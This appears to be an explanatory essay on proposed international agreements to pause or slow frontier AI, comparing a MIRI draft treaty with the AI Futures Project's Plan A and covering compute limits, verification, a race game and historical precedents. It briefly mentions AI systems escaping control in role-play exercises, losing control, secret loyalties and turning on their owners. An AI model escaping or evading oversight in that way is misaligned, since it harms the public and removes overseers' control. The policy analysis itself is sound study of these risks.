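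Polls about the pace of AI also don't measure what people would give up for a slowdown. Voters who want AI to develop more slowly might change their minds if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment or letting China take the lead. A kill switch is easier to support because most people expect to lose nothing by it. A more useful poll would describe a specific measure, including how long it would last and who could end it, and ask whether people would still want it if other countries refused to join.

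## International agreements to slow or prohibit AI

A national limit on AI is less effective if companies abroad can continue without one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the US alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer slowdown would need almost every country that could build frontier AI to take part.

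Two groups have worked out in detail what such an agreement could look like. A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends "Plan A", in which the US and China let AI development continue at a speed both can accept.

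Plan A would make progress gradual in the strict sense, because it forbids the sudden acceleration that automated AI research might cause. Progress would still be fast. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown.

### The October 2025 statement

The MIRI draft describes how governments could carry out the ban on developing superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025. Signatories to the institute's call include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans wanted developers to hold off until superintelligence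 was demonstrably safe and controllable.

Scientists and the public might not accept superintelligence at the same time. Scientists could agree that it was safe while voters still rejected it, perhaps because it would take their jobs, and the ban would stay in place. Or voters might want superintelligence for new medical treatments before scientists were satisfied that it was safe. The signatories did not say who would decide whether a consensus existed.

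Scher and colleagues suggest more specific grounds for lifting a ban. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the work. World leaders could add conditions, such as a plan for unemployment, though each one would make the ban more likely to be permanent.

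### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute companies have already used to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

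Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore quickly train a model that requires approval, but not a prohibited one.

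The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the inspections. Without this ban, better training methods would let developers build stronger models within the same limit. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and would exempt work on particular applications, such as self-driving cars.

The US and China would lead an executive council that other powerful countries could join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

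### Plan A

The Plan A scenario also begins with a halt, but a short one. The US and China agree in 2029 to stop training new models for about six months while they work out the details. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the scenario, companies resume training in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

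During the slowdown, companies would have to make nearly all their AI research public. *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes separate data centres for research and for serving customers. The research centres would log their code, experiments and training runs, and anyone could ask to see them, but model weights would stay inside the centres. Outside scientists could then check a company's claims about safety, and companies would have less reason to race. For example, a company that adopted a more efficient design whose reasoning people can't read would give up some safety and gain no lead if its competitors could copy the design immediately.

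Capping outgoing data at about one megabyte a second would make the weights harder to steal, but a thief using the whole connection could still copy a one-terabyte model in 12 days. Everyone would, however, be able to see the unusual outgoing traffic.

Open research would also help more companies and countries reach the frontier. The AI Futures Project wants several developers to have similar systems, so that no company or government has the only powerful AI.

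The last part of the plan deals with overhang. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that if companies were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, by 2033 they might have enough extra chips to get there in a month. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails. New American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips could require one from the US. Alternatively, China could build its new data centres in Canada and the US could build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them with less risk of starting a world war.

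But the destruction would ruin both economies, so a country might break the agreement and bet that its rival would not respond. The threat would become less believable as businesses came to depend on AI. Slow diffusion would help because each country would have less to lose. Kokotajlo accepts that a country might get away with a moderately dangerous project, but he thinks its rivals would still act if they expected to lose everything.

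Tom Davidson suggests banning new data centres but letting researchers improve their methods. If the agreement collapsed, companies would need years to build more computing capacity. Kokotajlo likes the idea but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The MIRI draft restricts both large training runs and research, but would lose many of the benefits that Plan A keeps.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
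|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Prohibited | Allowed under a rising ceiling |
| Research on general AI | Mostly prohibited | Allowed in public |
| New data centres | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed if a rival can destroy them |
| Likely length | Possibly decades | About ten years |

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's reasons for rejecting a full halt. The group expects that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. It would favour a halt if it believed that an agreement could be stable and that training stronger systems early did little for safety. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like their own plan a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

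### What inspectors could count

AI chips are relatively easy to count because a handful of companies design them, a few factories make them, and most end up in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks the US and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor them would take a year or two to develop and would add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

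The danger from the other 1.5% of chips depends on how much AI progress relies on compute. If progress were proportional to compute, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need almost 17 years to do what the rest could do in three months. If progress were proportional to the square root of compute, the secret project would need about two years. The AI Futures Project estimates more than ten years, but *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

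Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects scarce compute to slow progress should also expect an agreement to be easier to enforce, and that anyone who fears a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence should be even more afraid of what today's largest data centres could do without an agreement.

A country can show inspectors what a particular data centre is doing, but it is much harder to show that it has no secret ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties, along with the risk that inspections reveal military or commercial secrets, but still says verification may be workable. Smuggling adds to the problem. The Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are, so it could be unable to prove that it was keeping its promises even if it was.

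New algorithms are even harder to keep secret, because a researcher can memorise a better training method and leave with it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of new methods would leak to secret projects if research were public, 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. The plan accepts the leaks because its greater concern is that badly informed regulators will approve something dangerous.

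Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. But a small team that did no large training runs would leave little evidence, and a single idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

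### A game between two rivals

Critics of a ban often say that no country would keep to it. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues use a simple game to test whether self-interest requires a race. Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement.

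Two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution, but it may still reach superintelligence first. Racing improves a country's chances of getting there first, but a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is equally bad for both countries. Winning and keeping control is worth 1, and losing to a country that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from losing control is C.

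Suppose the countries are level, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), the average payoffs are:

| A country's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Both would rather pause together than race together, so reliable inspections could be enough to end the race.

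If C is below about 1.6, each country should race regardless of what its rival does. If C is above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races, because joining the race makes a catastrophe more likely. Trust between the countries affects what they should do only when C is between those values.

A large lead can make agreement harder. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries paused. With C still at 3, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the country behind should race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader would have to offer its rival something to get it to pause.

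Nobody knows what value of C a government would use, and leaders act on how dangerous they believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised the risks of frontier AI in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence that countries are close to pausing, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. In the game, each country also chooses only once, whereas real governments could slow down a little, watch their rivals and adjust.

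### Whether China would join

American companies' calls for a slowdown will not lead to an agreement unless China's leaders see a reason to join one. Kokotajlo thought in July 2026 that these leaders probably did not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and that they believed their position would improve with time. He did not expect them to want a deal while they held these views. But he thought they might change their minds after more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or once they realised that America's larger supply of chips would keep it ahead.

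Plan A would make a substantial concession to China by letting Chinese companies see how American ones train their models. In return, the US would keep its lead in compute. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the US regulating its own companies, since China would be more likely to take an offer seriously if the US had already accepted limits.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the AI 2040 scenario, doubts that China will ever feel it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A confident China might see no need for intrusive inspections. A member of the AI 2040 team replied that if China did catch up, the US would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time.

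The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new kind of AI that learns on the job, but Chinese regulators consider it safe. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. A government might hesitate to let a rival destroy its data centres without first knowing how the two would settle disputes. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning that an AI project is dangerous might come from experts who disagree with one another. The team answered that it had deliberately left the details open, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race.

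### Surveillance and concentrated power

On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and develop narrow ones, such as AlphaFold. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

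The amount of surveillance an agreement requires depends on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. As long as it takes thousands, inspectors can watch large data centres and ignore laptops. Scher and colleagues accept that if training methods kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong. They would avoid this by stopping research on training methods, but then officials would have to monitor researchers. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against a pause of a year or two.

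Plan A raises a different privacy problem because it lets people use far more AI. Governments could inspect the data centres that serve customers, and by the 2030s those data centres might handle most business, politics and private advice. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan would cap AI use that leaves no records at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and other use at a million times that amount. The AI 2040 team replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private use. If so, governments should allow that larger share from the start.

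But one commenter argued that for every plan that protects ordinary people, there is a similar plan without the protections, which the governments in charge would choose. The team replied that its other options for building superintelligence would be worse. Public research would at least make it harder for a company or president to train AI systems with secret loyalties. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

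These replies are persuasive only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. If it is 50 years away, the surveillance would begin now to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen for decades.

Some critics also fear that restraint would help authoritarian states. The MIRI draft would give up America's technological lead and make China's government one of the two with the most power to decide what AI research is allowed worldwide. Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, and if countries began to cheat, the one that hid its research best would gain the advantage. Authoritarian governments can silence whistleblowers more easily than democracies can. Scher and colleagues answer that each country would also rely on its own intelligence services, so it would not have to trust its rivals' reports.

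### Earlier limits on dangerous technology

Biologists limited recombinant DNA research before large commercial interests had formed. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The researchers complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, was not founded until 1976. The biologists also knew they needed to use the pause to match each kind of experiment with suitable containment. The staff who signed Pacing the Frontier made a similar appeal, but they work for companies that are already competing for enormous sums, and nobody knows what containment would be enough for superintelligence.

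Countries also restricted the editing of human embryos before clinics had made much money from it. More than 70 of them prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway, announcing the birth of twin girls in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His experiment showed that one person can break such a limit. Other countries had no reason to follow because the experiment affected few people and gave China no military advantage, whereas a single breach of a ban on superintelligence could affect everyone.

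Most limits on nuclear weapons came after powerful governments had a stake in the weapons. In 1946, when only the US had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty let those five keep them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Later agreements helped reduce the number of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

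AI resembles nuclear weapons more than the other two cases, because rival powers want it and building it takes scarce equipment that inspectors can find. But AI is also a profitable product with hundreds of millions of users, and building a given system takes less and less equipment. Kokotajlo points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might turn on the country that owns it, so even the country leading the race has a reason to stop. This favours agreement only if that country believes the danger is real.

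Past arms control agreements also suggest how long an AI agreement might last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is meant to be completed within that range. MIRI's ban might have to outlast almost every comparable treaty, and it would have to start after companies and governments had invested heavily in AI.

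### If progress is slow

If AI capabilities grew slowly, diplomats would have more time to negotiate and engineers would have more time to build monitoring equipment. A lead of a few months would also be less valuable. In the game with two evenly matched countries, halving the winner's advantage lowers the value of C at which a joint pause becomes possible from about 1.6 to 0.3.

But leaders who saw little sign of danger would also assign a lower value to C. If the winner's advantage halved and C fell from 3 to 1, the countries could still agree to pause, but if C fell to 0.2, they would keep racing no matter how much time they had to talk. China would also have less reason to accept Plan A if falling a few months behind no longer seemed dangerous.

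The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. In several of them the US and China agreed to shut AI down, usually after an AI had escaped and it was too late. The players started from the group's own assumptions, so the exercises are weak evidence about real governments. But in 2026 the Trump administration suddenly went from opposing AI regulation to restricting Anthropic's models. If progress were slow, a shock that large might not come for many years.

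Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then add limits later if there were the political will. For example, they could tell each other where their large data centres are and how many chips those contain. Countries would lose little by doing this if AI improved slowly. They could lose much more by waiting, because every year of untracked chip sales leaves more chips for inspectors to find.
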